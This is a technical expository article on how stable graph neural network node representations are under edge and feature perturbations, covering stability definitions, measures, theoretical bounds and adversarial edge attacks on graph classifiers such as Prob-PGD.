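# Stability of node representations in graph neural networks under input perturbation, and whether contrastive training can enforce it

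## What does it mean for a node representation to be stable?

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Most graphs of practical interest also have features, a list of numbers for each node that might record which words occur in a paper. A graph neural network computes a new vector for each node from the node's own features and the nodes around it. This vector is called the node representation, or embedding, and the network is called the encoder. A simpler program then uses the representations for tasks such as classifying nodes or predicting missing links.

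A node representation is stable if it moves little when the input to a fixed, trained encoder changes slightly. Relying on a node's neighbours to compute its vector usually helps, but it means that the vector can change when nothing about the node itself has changed. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes bot accounts that add or remove connections in a social network to mislead a trained fake-news detector. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) notes that in credit scoring, fraudsters can fake connections to high-credit customers. Real data sets also contain missing and mistaken edges that nobody introduced deliberately.

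### From a graph to a vector

Two matrices describe the input. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of features per node. Cora, a citation network used in many experiments in this field, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, seven subject classes and 1,433 features per paper.

The standard encoder is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One layer of it computes

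$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the current vector of every node, one per row, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $\tilde A = A + I$ adds a link from each node to itself, so that a node's own vector counts in the sum. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix of link counts, self-links included. Training sets the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The same rule is easier to follow for a single node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$ and link count $\tilde d_v$:

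$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}}\; h_u^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\Big).$$

Each node takes a weighted sum of its own features and its neighbours' features, with more weight on neighbours that have fewer links. A second layer does the same with the first layer's output, which brings in the neighbours' neighbours, and $k$ layers include nodes up to $k$ steps away. Kipf and Welling used two layers and took class scores directly from the second. In representation learning, the last layer's output is the node representation, and a separate classifier takes it as input.

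A made-up example shows how adding an edge can change a representation. A one-layer network has a single feature per node, a weight of 1 and no $\sigma$. An account that spreads false stories has the feature value +1, as do its two neighbours, each of which has one further link. Counting each node's link to itself, all three nodes have 3 links, so all three weights are 1/3 and the account's representation is exactly 1. A detector flags the account whenever this number is positive. A bot with an innocent-looking profile, at −1 and with no other links, then connects to the account. The account's weight on itself falls to 0.25 and its weight on each old neighbour to about 0.29, while the bot gets the largest weight, about 0.35, because it has so few links. The representation drops to 0.47. A second such bot lowers it to 0.08 and a third to −0.23, so the detector stops flagging the account. Deleting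 one of the two genuine links instead would only have lowered the representation from 1 to 0.91.

The deletion did little because the neighbours were similar to the account and to each other. The tendency of connected nodes to share a class or similar features is called homophily. Older methods for spreading labels over a graph assumed homophily, and Kipf and Welling warned that this assumption can be too narrow, since an edge need not mean similarity. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) names homophily as one of the effects that help these networks classify nodes. Under strong homophily, the neighbourhood sum mostly repeats the information in the node's own features, so deleting one edge has little effect. Inserting an edge between dissimilar nodes does more damage, at least in a sum like this one.

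### What counts as a small change

Researchers mostly study the effects of removing edges, inserting edges and altering node features. Jin and colleagues also include the injection of new nodes, which would describe the bots in the example if someone created them to perturb the graph. Work on random change mostly uses edge removal. In *Learning node representations against perturbations* (2024), Chen, Pan and colleagues drop edges at random at a rate of 30%, and in some experiments add small Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise to the features. They leave out random insertion, partly because the number of possible new edges grows with the square of the number of nodes and partly because they expect insertions to add much more noise than removals.

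Whether 30% of the edges is a "slight" perturbation is open to question, and graphs offer no natural unit for deciding it. With an image one can cap the change to each pixel. An edge is either there or not. The usual substitute is a budget $\Delta$ on the number of changes, which Zügner and colleagues write as

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta,$$

with $X'$ and $A'$ for the perturbed graph. They thought a budget alone too weak, since a large one could leave a graph that looks plainly wrong, and they also required the attacker to preserve the overall distribution of link counts and the way features occur together.

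A count of changed edges also leaves out where they are in the graph. In *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026) deleted 10% of Cora's edges in several ways and measured the change to the adjacency matrix by its operator norm, the largest factor by which the difference matrix can stretch a vector. Random deletion gave 4.23, while deleting the same number of edges from the graph's densely connected core gave 9.20. An attack that chose deletions to worsen predictions gave 3.77, the smallest value. A perturbation can therefore be harmful even if it is small by a reasonable measure of size.

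An attacker can change how a graph neural network classifies a node without altering that node. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target, whose classification the attacker wants to change, from the nodes the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker controls the target itself. In an influencer attack, the attacker alters only other nodes, as when a fraudster hijacks a few accounts to change the classification of an account he doesn't control.

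Stability also depends on when the perturbation occurs. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the encoder's weights are fixed. A poisoning attack changes it before or during training, so the encoder learns from the altered graph. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) applies the same distinction to language models that take graphs as input. The distinction is harder to draw for node classification, because researchers commonly train on one large graph that already contains the test nodes, with only their labels hidden. An attacker who alters a test node has therefore altered the training data too. Zügner and colleagues concluded that evasion was less realistic in that setting, and they retrained the network on the perturbed graph.

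The definition above assumes a fixed encoder, so it covers evasion attacks and random noise added after training. Poisoning is different because the network is retrained on the altered graph. A node's vector may then differ because the input changed or because the weights did, and the distance between the old and new vectors does not separate the two causes.

### Stability, smoothness and identifiability

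Chen and colleagues list stability alongside two other properties that a good encoder should have, smoothness and identifiability. Smoothness means that an anchor node and a related node that shares an edge with it have similar representations. Identifiability means that the anchor and an unrelated node elsewhere in the graph have clearly different ones. Stability involves only the anchor, whose representation should stay nearly the same after some of the edges around it disappear.

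A node's representation is stable if its vectors in two versions of the graph are close. Smoothness also requires two vectors to be close, but they belong to different nodes in the same graph. Stability alone does not make a representation useful. An encoder that gave every node the same vector would be perfectly stable and smooth, but no classifier could use its output to tell nodes apart. Identifiability rules out such encoders.

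Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, give stability an exact form. They collect a node's features and its row of edges into one vector $b_u$ and call an encoder stable if

$$\|\mathrm{ENC}(\tilde u) - \mathrm{ENC}(u)\|_p \le L\,\|\tilde b_u - b_u\|_p,$$

where $\tilde u$ is the same node after the perturbation and $L$ is a constant, the Lipschitz constant. Removing one edge changes one entry of $b_u$ from 1 to 0, so the right-hand side is then just $L$, and an encoder with $L = 0.5$ could move the node by at most 0.5. On a fixed graph most encoders will satisfy the inequality for some $L$, which means that the size of $L$ carries all the content. The definition also has a gap. Since $b_u$ records only the node's own features and edges, the inequality does not address influencer attacks, where $b_u$ stays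 the same and the representation moves anyway. How large the movement can get is the subject of the next section.

### Other things called stability

Machine learning had a use for the word before graph neural networks did. Algorithmic stability is a property of the training procedure. Verma and Zhang (2019), in *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, study a strong version of it, uniform stability. Let $A_S$ be the model that results from training on a set $S$, and $A_{S\setminus i}$ the model that results when one example is left out. The procedure is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if

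$$\sup_{S,z}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(A_S, z)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(A_{S\setminus i}, z)]\,\big| \le \beta,$$

that is, if leaving out an example never changes the expected loss $\ell$ on any data point $z$ by more than $\beta$. The point of such a result is generalisation: a procedure that depends little on any one example should do about as well on new data as on its training data.

Uniform stability under changes to the training set is a different property from stability under input perturbation and does not guarantee it. A training procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same network is uniformly stable with $\beta = 0$, but that network's output may still change sharply when an edge is missing. Published work does confuse the two properties. Chen and colleagues cite Verma and Zhang to support the claim that most graph neural networks are fragile to perturbed inputs, although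 Verma and Zhang's theorem concerns changes to the training set.

Stability between training runs is a separate property, since it concerns changes to the network rather than attacks or noise in the graph. In *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022) trained 50 networks per data set on identical data, changing only the random initial weights. Overall accuracy hardly differed between runs, but the predictions for individual nodes did. On CiteSeer, another citation network, their GCNs were all close to 69% accurate, yet any two of them disagreed on about 7% of the nodes on average. Across data sets, up to a third of the misclassified nodes differed from run to run. Vectors from different runs are also hard to compare directly, because two encoders may produce the same arrangement of nodes in rotated form, which changes every vector without changing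 the information they carry.

*Representation Integrity in Temporal Graph Learning Methods* (Kooshafar, 2025) describes another sense of stability, for graphs that change over time, in which changes in a representation should match changes in the graph. A node whose surroundings have really changed should get a new vector. Stability is desirable only under changes that should not matter to the task, and no distance formula can identify those changes.

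### Measuring the movement

Linear evaluation, the most common test of node representations, does not measure their stability when it is run only on the clean graph. Researchers freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on the representations of some labelled nodes and count its correct answers on others. On Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, Chen and colleagues train the classifier on 60 labelled papers and test it on 1,000. A linear classifier can do little by itself, so a good score has to come from the representations. Measuring how much the representations move requires perturbing the graph, and researchers use three measures for this.

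The first measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. It can be used to compare a node's clean and perturbed representations. Chen and colleagues instead compare perturbed representations with one another. They perturb the graph ten times by dropping edges, and use the fixed encoder to compute a representation of each test node each time. They rescale the resulting similarity tables before averaging them, so their published averages can be used to rank methods but are not raw cosines.

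Theorists tend to measure stability by the norm of the difference between the clean and perturbed vectors. Gany and colleagues compute this norm over all nodes together, with features and weights held fixed, and look for the worst case. Zhang and colleagues square the norm and average it over randomly drawn features, arguing that worst cases can be unrepresentative. *Stability Analysis of Signed Graphs under Structural Perturbations* (2026) applies the same average-case approach to graphs whose edges are either positive or negative.

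The third measure is the share of nodes whose predicted label flips. Agarwal and colleagues call it the instability score and compute it after adding random noise to the features. They tested it on three graphs in which each node is a person and the task is a yes-or-no decision. For a plain GCN, 11.8% of predictions flipped on a graph of 1,000 German bank clients, 22.0% on a graph of 18,876 defendants released on bail, and 5.6% on a graph of 30,000 credit-card holders. Those rates are high for decisions of this kind, especially since the noise was random and not chosen by an attacker. A more accurate model can also be less stable. On the bail graph, GraphSAGE, another common encoder, separated the two classes better than the GCN (91.3 against 86.5, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect), but 41.2% of its predictions flipped.

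Each measure misses something. Predictions can flip from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so accuracy may even rise. When Zhang and colleagues randomly changed 5% of the edges in a collection of molecule graphs, their GCN's accuracy at classifying whole molecules rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The norm depends on scale, since multiplying all of an encoder's outputs by ten makes them move ten times as far without changing the information they carry. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so it can miss a large change. In the bot example, two bots shrink the representation from 1 to 0.08, nearly to the detector's threshold, but the cosine between the two values is still 1.

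### When movement changes a prediction

What connects distance to labels is the margin. A linear classifier gives each class $c$ a score $w_c \cdot z + b_c$ for a representation $z$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose class $a$ beats class $b$ by a margin $m$, and write $w = w_a - w_b$ for the difference between their weight vectors. If a perturbation moves the representation by $\delta$, the new margin is

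$$m + w\cdot\delta \;\ge\; m - \|w\|\,\|\delta\|,$$

which stays positive as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\|w\|}.$$

Any movement shorter than this distance leaves the prediction unchanged, whatever its direction. With more than two classes, the distance is the smallest of the ratios computed for each rival class. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derived it for image classifiers in *DeepFool*. The formula is exact only for linear classifiers, and for others it serves as a step in a search. Linear evaluation applies a linear classifier to the node representations, so the formula is exact for them.

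In the bot example, suppose the two classes have scores $z$ and $-z$, so the weight difference is 2. The clean account has $z = 1$, so its margin is 2 and the safe distance is 1. One bot moves the representation by 0.53 and two bots move it by 0.92, both within the safe distance. Three bots move it by 1.23, and the label flips.

The ratio also corrects for scale, because an encoder with outputs ten times as large has safe distances ten times as large. It shows why identifiability matters for robustness as well. If the anchor and the unrelated node belong to different predicted classes, moving the anchor onto the unrelated node would change its label, so the safe distance cannot exceed the distance between them. Nodes that are close together but in different predicted classes therefore have small safe distances.

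A movement longer than the safe distance may or may not change the label. A movement at right angles to $w$ leaves the margin between those two classes unchanged however long it is, whereas a movement straight against $w$ flips the label as soon as it passes $m/\|w\|$. This helps explain an odd result from Zhang and colleagues, who changed 1,000 edges of Cora and measured movement and accuracy, averaged over ten trained networks. One of their encoders was a simplified graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' vectors without dividing by link counts. Random changes moved its representations by a total of 974 and lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 71.8%. An older algorithm that seeks the largest worst-case movement moved them by 16,901, about seventeen times as far, but lowered accuracy only to 73.8%. The gap between 71.8% and 73.8% is within the spread between networks, but the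 extra movement clearly did no extra harm. The total across Cora's 2,708 nodes may also be large because a few of them moved very far.

How far representations move still matters. Zhang and colleagues' own attack, which picks edges for their average effect, moved the same encoder's representations by 43,565 and cut its accuracy to 56.7%. Across three data sets and three encoders, it caused the largest movement of the methods they compared in all nine cases and the largest loss of accuracy in eight.

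## How far can a small change to the graph move a representation?

The simplest encoder that uses the graph represents each node by the mean of its neighbours' features. Suppose a node has four neighbours, each with the feature value 1, so its representation is also 1. Removing one neighbour leaves the mean at 1, but adding a fifth with the value −1 lowers it by 0.4, to 0.6. If the node had started with 100 such neighbours, adding one with the value −1 would have lowered the mean by only about 0.02.

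Two formulas cover every case of this kind. For a node with $d$ neighbours (its degree) and a mean of $\mu$, the mean moves by

$$\frac{b-\mu}{d+1}\ \text{ when a neighbour with value } b \text{ arrives},\qquad \frac{\mu-a}{d-1}\ \text{ when a neighbour with value } a \text{ leaves}.$$

Each formula divides a dissimilarity by roughly the node's degree. A node therefore moves far if it has few links and the neighbour that is added or removed differs from the rest. The formulas don't make insertion inherently worse than removal. If one of the four original neighbours had the value −1, the mean would be 0.5, and cutting that edge would move it to 1, a larger shift than the insertion caused. Under homophily, though, a node has few dissimilar neighbours to remove, while someone inserting an edge can choose the new neighbour from the whole graph.

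A high degree protects a node's representation only if the encoder divides by link counts. An encoder that just sums the neighbours' values gives 4 in the example, and removing a neighbour with value 1 or adding one with value −1 lowers the sum to 3. With 100 neighbours, either change still moves the sum by 1. The simplified GIN from the previous section sums in this way, while the GCN divides by link counts.

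A second layer passes the change on to the node's neighbours. If the node's first-layer value falls from 1 to 0.6 and one of its neighbours has ten neighbours, that neighbour's second-layer mean falls by 0.04, although none of its own edges changed.

### Bounds for the worst case

To prove something about all nodes and all inputs at once, theorists work with graph filters. Let $S$ be a symmetric matrix that describes the graph, such as the adjacency matrix or the GCN's normalised version of it, and let $x$ hold one number per node. Multiplying $x$ by $S$ replaces each node's number with a weighted sum over its neighbours, and multiplying again brings in nodes two steps away. A graph filter is a weighted sum of such steps,

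$$H(S)\,x = h_0\,x + h_1\,Sx + h_2\,S^2x + \dots$$

A GCN layer consists only of the filter $Sx$, its weights and the function $\sigma$. Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro (2020) point out in *Graph Neural Networks* that neighbourhood aggregation in general amounts to a filter without higher powers of $S$, so stability results for filters apply to it too.

Some patterns of node values, the eigenvectors $v_i$ of $S$, come out of the multiplication unchanged except for a factor: $Sv_i = \lambda_i v_i$. The filter also only rescales them, by the factor

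$$h(\lambda_i) = h_0 + h_1\lambda_i + h_2\lambda_i^2 + \dots$$

The function $h$ is the filter's frequency response. Its shape depends only on the filter's coefficients, and the graph determines the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ at which the filter evaluates it. Changing an edge shifts these eigenvalues and rotates the eigenvectors. Where $h$ is steep, even a small shift in $\lambda_i$ changes the factor $h(\lambda_i)$ considerably.

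Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, derive a bound from this. They assume that $h$ never exceeds 1 in size and that its steepness has a limit $C$, the Lipschitz condition:

$$|h(\lambda_2)-h(\lambda_1)| \le C\,|\lambda_2-\lambda_1|.$$

Let $\hat S$ be the matrix of the perturbed graph and $\varepsilon$ the operator norm of $S - \hat S$, computed after matching the nodes of the two graphs as well as possible. For any input of length 1, the filter's output then moves by at most

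$$C\,(1+\delta\sqrt N)\,\varepsilon,$$

plus terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. $N$ is the number of nodes. The number $\delta$ measures how badly the eigenvectors of the perturbation line up with those of the graph, and it cannot exceed 8. Training can lower $C$, which belongs to the filter, but it has no influence on $\delta$.

This first version measures perturbations in absolute terms, so a change of 0.1 counts the same on an edge of weight 0.2 as on one of weight 50. Gama and colleagues prefer a relative measure, in which $\hat S = S + ES + SE$ and $\varepsilon$ is the size of $E$. The simplest case is a graph in which every edge weight grows by 1%. All the eigenvalues then grow by 1% too, so an eigenvalue of 1 shifts by 0.01 and an eigenvalue of 100 shifts by 1. Under the Lipschitz condition with $C=1$, the factor at the larger eigenvalue could change by as much as 1. To rule this out,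 they use a stricter condition that they call integral Lipschitz:

$$|h(\lambda_2)-h(\lambda_1)| \le C\,\frac{|\lambda_2-\lambda_1|}{|\lambda_1+\lambda_2|/2}.$$

The curve must flatten out as $\lambda$ grows, so the factor changes by at most about $0.01\,C$, however large the eigenvalue. A flat curve gives different patterns nearly the same factor, so stability conflicts with telling nodes apart. The next section discusses this conflict.

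The bound for integral Lipschitz filters is $2C(1+\delta\sqrt N)\,\varepsilon$. If the perturbation scales all edges by nearly the same factor, the bound tightens to $2C\varepsilon$, which doesn't depend on $N$. The tighter bound is of little use when the graph loses a few edges and the rest stay the same, because that change is far from uniform scaling.

For a network of $L$ layers with $F$ features in each hidden layer, the bound becomes

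$$\Delta\,L\,F^{L-1}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ now stands for the filter's constant, for example $C(1+\delta\sqrt N)$. The factor $L$ appears because each layer adds an error of its own. The factor $F^{L-1}$ appears because each feature is a sum of $F$ filtered features from the layer below. It is absent from the bound that the same three researchers give for networks with one feature per layer in a shorter paper, *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019).

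This bound is loose on Cora, which has 2,708 nodes. With $\delta$ at its ceiling of 8, the factor $1+\delta\sqrt N$ is about 417. The GCN's filter $Sx$ has the frequency response $h(\lambda)=\lambda$, so $C$ is 1, and the filter changes by exactly $S-\hat S$, which has size $\varepsilon$. The theorem's bound on that change is about $417\,\varepsilon$. Two layers and 64 features multiply the bound by another 128, to about $53{,}400\,\varepsilon$.

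The output of such a network is a sum of 64 filtered signals. If the input has length 1 and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, each signal has length at most 1, so any two outputs are at most 128 apart. The bound is therefore informative only below 128, which requires $\varepsilon$ to be less than about 0.0024. The average node in Cora has five links, counting the one to itself. Deleting an edge between two such nodes changes an entry of the GCN's matrix from 0.2 to 0, which makes $\varepsilon$ at least 0.2, more than eighty times too large. At the ceiling value of $\delta$, the theorem gives no informative bound for deleting a typical edge.

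Gama and colleagues say that their bounds are not tight, and their experiments confirm it. They built a graph of 1,582 films, with edges between films that had received similar ratings, and trained networks to predict how a user would rate *Star Wars*. One network could learn any filter. For another, they added to the training loss a penalty on the largest value of $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|$, which pushes the filters towards the integral Lipschitz condition. They then rebuilt the graph from fewer ratings and ran the trained networks on it. The penalised network's output changed roughly a tenth as much as the other's, and its prediction error on the original graph was practically the same (0.83 against 0.84). The penalty needs tuning, though. In the shorter paper, they warn that too heavy a penalty makes the network perfectly stable but useless, because it pushes all coefficients to zero.

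In the experiment, flatter filters made the output more stable, which supports the theory's account of causes. The experiment does not address attacks, because Gama and colleagues focus on errors in estimating the graph and changes over time.

Tighter bounds come from looking at which edges change. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, consider rewiring that leaves every degree as it was. Each rewiring deletes two edges, $u$–$v$ and $u'$–$v'$, and adds $u$–$u'$ and $v$–$v'$. The normalised matrix then changes by at most

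$$\|E\| \le \max_u \frac{2\,r_u}{\sqrt{d_u\,s_u}},$$

where $r_u$ is the number of rewirings that involve node $u$, $d_u$ is its degree and $s_u$ is the smallest degree among its neighbours. The reasoning is short. Each rewiring changes two entries in the row for $u$, no entry is larger than $1/\sqrt{d_u s_u}$, and the operator norm of a symmetric matrix cannot exceed its largest row sum. One rewiring among nodes of degree 4 gives at most 0.5, and among nodes of degree 100 at most 0.02. This is the lesson of the mean again, now for the whole matrix. The maximum over nodes adds a further point: ten rewirings around one node raise the bound tenfold, while ten in separate parts of the graph need not raise it at all.

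An earlier paper by the same group, *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* (2020), extends the bound to GCNs. As Zhang and colleagues quote it, the output of a GCN with $L$ layers and one input feature of length 1 moves by at most $L\,\|E\|$ times the norms of its weight matrices. If those norms are 1, one rewiring among nodes of degree 4 can move the output of a two-layer GCN by at most 1. The output is never longer than 1, so two outputs could be up to 2 apart, and the bound rules out distances above 1.

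When many edges change, even $\|E\|$ can be a poor guide to how far representations move. Nguyen, He and Wai (2021), in *On the Stability of Low Pass Graph Filter*, study filters that mainly keep patterns varying slowly across the graph. They prove that the stability of such a filter depends on how much the rewiring disturbs the graph's communities, which are groups of nodes with many links inside and few between. In the stochastic block model, a standard random model of graphs with communities, the difference between the filters on the original and rewired graphs shrinks to zero as the number of nodes grows, even though many edges differ. Rewiring links within communities may therefore be harmless even when moving the same number of links between communities would not be.

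### Links lost at random

A worst-case bound has to allow for the most harmful perturbation of a given size. Accidental damage is rarely that bad. Gao, Isufi and Ribeiro (2021), in *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks to Stochastic Perturbations*, analyse the case in which every edge fails independently with probability $q$. They have physical networks in mind, such as wireless sensors that compute the filter by exchanging messages, so they draw the failures afresh for each exchange. For an input $x$, the expected squared movement of a filter's output is at most

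$$N\,\alpha\,C_L^2\;q\;\|x\|^2,$$

plus terms of order $q^2$. $C_L$ limits the steepness of the frequency response, as $C$ did above, and $\alpha$ is the largest degree in the graph if $S$ is the adjacency matrix.

To a first approximation, the expected squared movement grows at most in proportion to the loss rate $q$. For example, a node might sum four neighbours that each have value 1. Usually no edge fails and the sum stays at 4. With probability about $4q$, one edge fails and the sum changes by 1, so the expected squared change is about $4q$. The root-mean-square distance is therefore about $2\sqrt{q}$, which doubles when the loss rate quadruples.

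The approximation is accurate only when $q$ is small. At a loss rate of 1%, the expected squared change for this node is 0.041, close to the $4q$ estimate of 0.04. At 30%, the rate at which Chen and colleagues dropped edges, it is 2.28, nearly double the estimate of 1.2, because several edges are often lost at once and their effects add up before being squared.

For a network, the bound has the additional factor $L^2F^{2L-2}$ if $\sigma$ never enlarges differences. The constant is about 89 million times $C_L^2$ for a graph of Cora's size, with $L = 2$ layers, $F = 64$ features and $\alpha = 2$, the smallest value that Gao and colleagues consider. This bound, too, is much more informative about how the movement scales than about how large it is.

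Gao and colleagues tested only low rates of edge loss, from 1% to 6%. In one experiment, a network had to find the source of a signal spreading through a graph of 100 nodes. With no edges lost, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 86% for a purely linear filter bank. Accuracy fell little for either at the lowest loss rates, but it fell further as the rate rose, especially for the linear filter bank. With the rate fixed at 3%, accuracy fell more when there were more filters, more steps per filter or more nodes in the graph, as the bound would suggest. The effect of depth matched the bound less well, because two layers were more stable than one and stability declined only when more were added. They analyze only failing edges and leave added edges to future work, although the mean-aggregation example suggests that added edges are more dangerous.

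### Averaging over the features

Gao and colleagues make the edges random and let the features be anything. Zhang and colleagues do the reverse: they fix the change to the graph and average over the features. Write $E = g(S) - g(S_p)$ for the difference between a filter on the clean graph and the same filter on the perturbed one. A feature $x$ then moves the output by $Ex$, and the squared length of this vector is

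$$\|Ex\|^2 = x^\top E^\top E\,x = \sum_{i,j} x_i x_j\,(E^\top E)_{ij}.$$

If $x$ is random, taking the average replaces each product $x_i x_j$ with its expected value $K_{ij}$. The result is their first theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Ex\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,(E^\top E)_{ij} = \langle K, E^\top E\rangle.$$

This is an equation, so it has no slack. The matrix $K$ records how the features of any two nodes vary together. $K_{ij}$ is positive if the features of nodes $i$ and $j$ tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to have opposite signs. The equation depends on the change to the graph only through $E^\top E$. Because it also depends on $K$, the same perturbation can be serious for one kind of feature and harmless for another.

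Suppose first that the features have no structure, so $x$ is a unit vector equally likely to point in any direction. Then $K$ is the identity matrix divided by $N$. Adding one edge to a plain adjacency matrix changes two of its entries by 1, so the expected squared movement is $2/N$, or about 0.0007 on Cora. The worst case is 1, which requires a feature that is zero everywhere except at the two ends of the new edge. When few edges change, the average is always far below the worst case, because most features have small values at the affected nodes.

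In practice, $K$ has to be estimated from data, and Zhang and colleagues mostly compute it from the columns of the feature matrix $X$. Up to a constant factor, the formula then gives $\|EX\|^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $EX$, which measures how far the filter's output moves on those features. The probabilistic language therefore matters less here than it might seem. The practical advantage over worst-case analysis is that the calculation uses the actual features instead of the most harmful possible ones.

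Several layers turn the equation back into a bound. For $d$ input features, the expected squared movement is at most

$$d\;C_\sigma^{2L}\,C^{2L-2}\prod_{j=1}^{L}\|\Theta^{(j)}\|^2\;\Big((L-1)\,\|E\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(K) + \langle K, E^\top E\rangle\Big).$$

Here $C$ bounds the norm of the filter on both graphs, $C_\sigma$ bounds the steepness of $\sigma$, and $\Theta^{(j)}$ holds the weights of layer $j$. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(K)$ is the expected squared length of a feature. Only the last term depends on how the perturbation and the features interact. The term before it comes from the later layers, where $K$ no longer describes the inputs because they have already passed through $\sigma$.

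The published proof has a gap. One step assumes that the squared length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their squared lengths, which is false when the vectors point in similar directions. Multiplying the whole bound by $L$ fixes this. For features of length 1, the repaired bound limits the squared movement to $L(L-1)\|E\|^2 + L\langle K, E^\top E\rangle$, while the worst-case bound for GCNs from Kenlay and colleagues limits it to $L^2\|E\|^2$, with the same weight factors in both. Knowing the features can therefore lower the bound by at most a factor of 2 for two layers and 1.25 for five. The theory is exact for a single filter, but for a deep network it is only slightly better than the older one.

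### Which edge changes matter most

For the simplest filters the formula can be split up edge by edge. Take the plain adjacency matrix, so that each node adds up its neighbours' values. Every changed pair $u,v$ contributes $K_{uu}+K_{vv}$, whether the edge appears or disappears. In addition, every two changed pairs that share a node, $u,v$ and $u,v'$, contribute

$$2\,\sigma_{uv}\,\sigma_{uv'}\,K_{vv'},$$

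where $\sigma_{uv}$ is $+1$ for an added edge and $-1$ for a deleted one. These coupling terms can be larger than everything else.

Suppose every node has the value 1 or −1, so that a single changed edge contributes 2 to the total squared change. Two edges added in separate parts of the graph contribute 4. If both edges connect to the same node $u$ and the two new neighbours always have the same value, the sum at $u$ changes by 2, which is 4 when squared, and the sum at each new neighbour changes by 1, for a total of 6. If the new neighbours always have opposite values, their effects at $u$ cancel and the total is only 2. When the neighbours' values all match, the advantage of concentrating changes grows quickly with the number of edges. Twenty edges added around one node contribute 420, compared with 40 for twenty separate edges.

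With one insertion and one deletion, the signs reverse, so the two changes reinforce each other if the lost and new neighbours have opposing values. In a graph whose two communities have opposite values, the most harmful pattern is therefore to cut a node's links to its own community and connect it to the other. An older attack, DICE, used this pattern as a rule of thumb, and Zhang and colleagues offer their formula as an explanation of why it works.

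The second example is the Laplacian, $D - A$ (with $D$ the diagonal matrix of degrees), a filter that sums the differences between a node and its neighbours. Each changed edge contributes $2R(u,v)$, where $R(u,v)$ is the expected squared difference between the features of its two ends. As in the mean-aggregation example, adding or deleting an edge between nodes with identical features has no effect. Changes that share a node again interact, through the term $R(u,v)+R(u,v')-R(v,v')$, which is added when the two changes are of the same type and subtracted when they are of opposite types.

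Zhang and colleagues conclude that changes around one node should all be insertions or all be deletions, because by the triangle inequality this term is never negative. That argument fails in general, since squared differences do not obey the triangle inequality. If $u$ has the value 1 and its two new neighbours have the values 0 and 2, the term is $1+1-4=-2$, and the two insertions cancel at $u$. The advice holds when features take only two values, and holds approximately when two communities differ clearly. Their demonstration used the second setting, and the patterns they recommend produced the largest movements for both filters over 100 sampled features.

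### An attack built on the formula

If $\langle K, E^\top E\rangle$ measures the movement, an attacker can look for the edge changes that make it largest. Zhang and colleagues' attack, Prob-PGD, does this with a limit of $m$ changed edges. Trying every combination is impractical, because Cora alone has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes. The algorithm instead gives each pair a number between 0 and 1 for the degree to which its edge changes. It increases the objective by taking repeated small steps along the gradient, and after each step it adjusts the numbers so that each stays between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most $m$. At the end it changes the $m$ pairs with the largest numbers. On Cora this takes nearly ten minutes on one GPU.

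The attacker needs the graph, the features and the type of filter, but not the labels or trained weights. The attack is task-agnostic in that sense, since it targets the representations and any damage to predictions is a by-product.

Zhang and colleagues compared Prob-PGD with random changes and with an algorithm of the same design that maximises the worst-case movement as defined by Kenlay, Thanou and Dong. On five small synthetic or social graphs and a protein graph, with 20 changed edges, Prob-PGD moved the outputs of single filters furthest overall. It also moved the representations furthest at every layer of five-layer GCNs with random weights, but its lead shrank in the later layers. This fits the theory, in which the features matter less as depth increases. Zhang and colleagues also mention oversmoothing, the tendency of deep GCNs to give all nodes similar vectors.

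They then ran evasion attacks on two-layer encoders they had trained with labels on clean graphs. The table shows the simplified GIN's results on Cora from the previous section alongside two others. It gives the accuracy after each attack, with the total movement of the representations in brackets. MUTAG is the previous section's collection of 188 molecule graphs in two classes.

| Encoder and data | No change | Random changes | Worst-case attack | Prob-PGD |
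|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 80.06% | 78.30% (93) | 78.47% (97) | 77.88% (106) |
| Simplified GIN, Cora | 74.92% | 71.75% (974) | 73.76% (16,901) | 56.67% (43,565) |
| Simplified GIN, MUTAG | 82.89% | 70.53% (28.6) | 76.32% (37.5) | 76.58% (96.3) |

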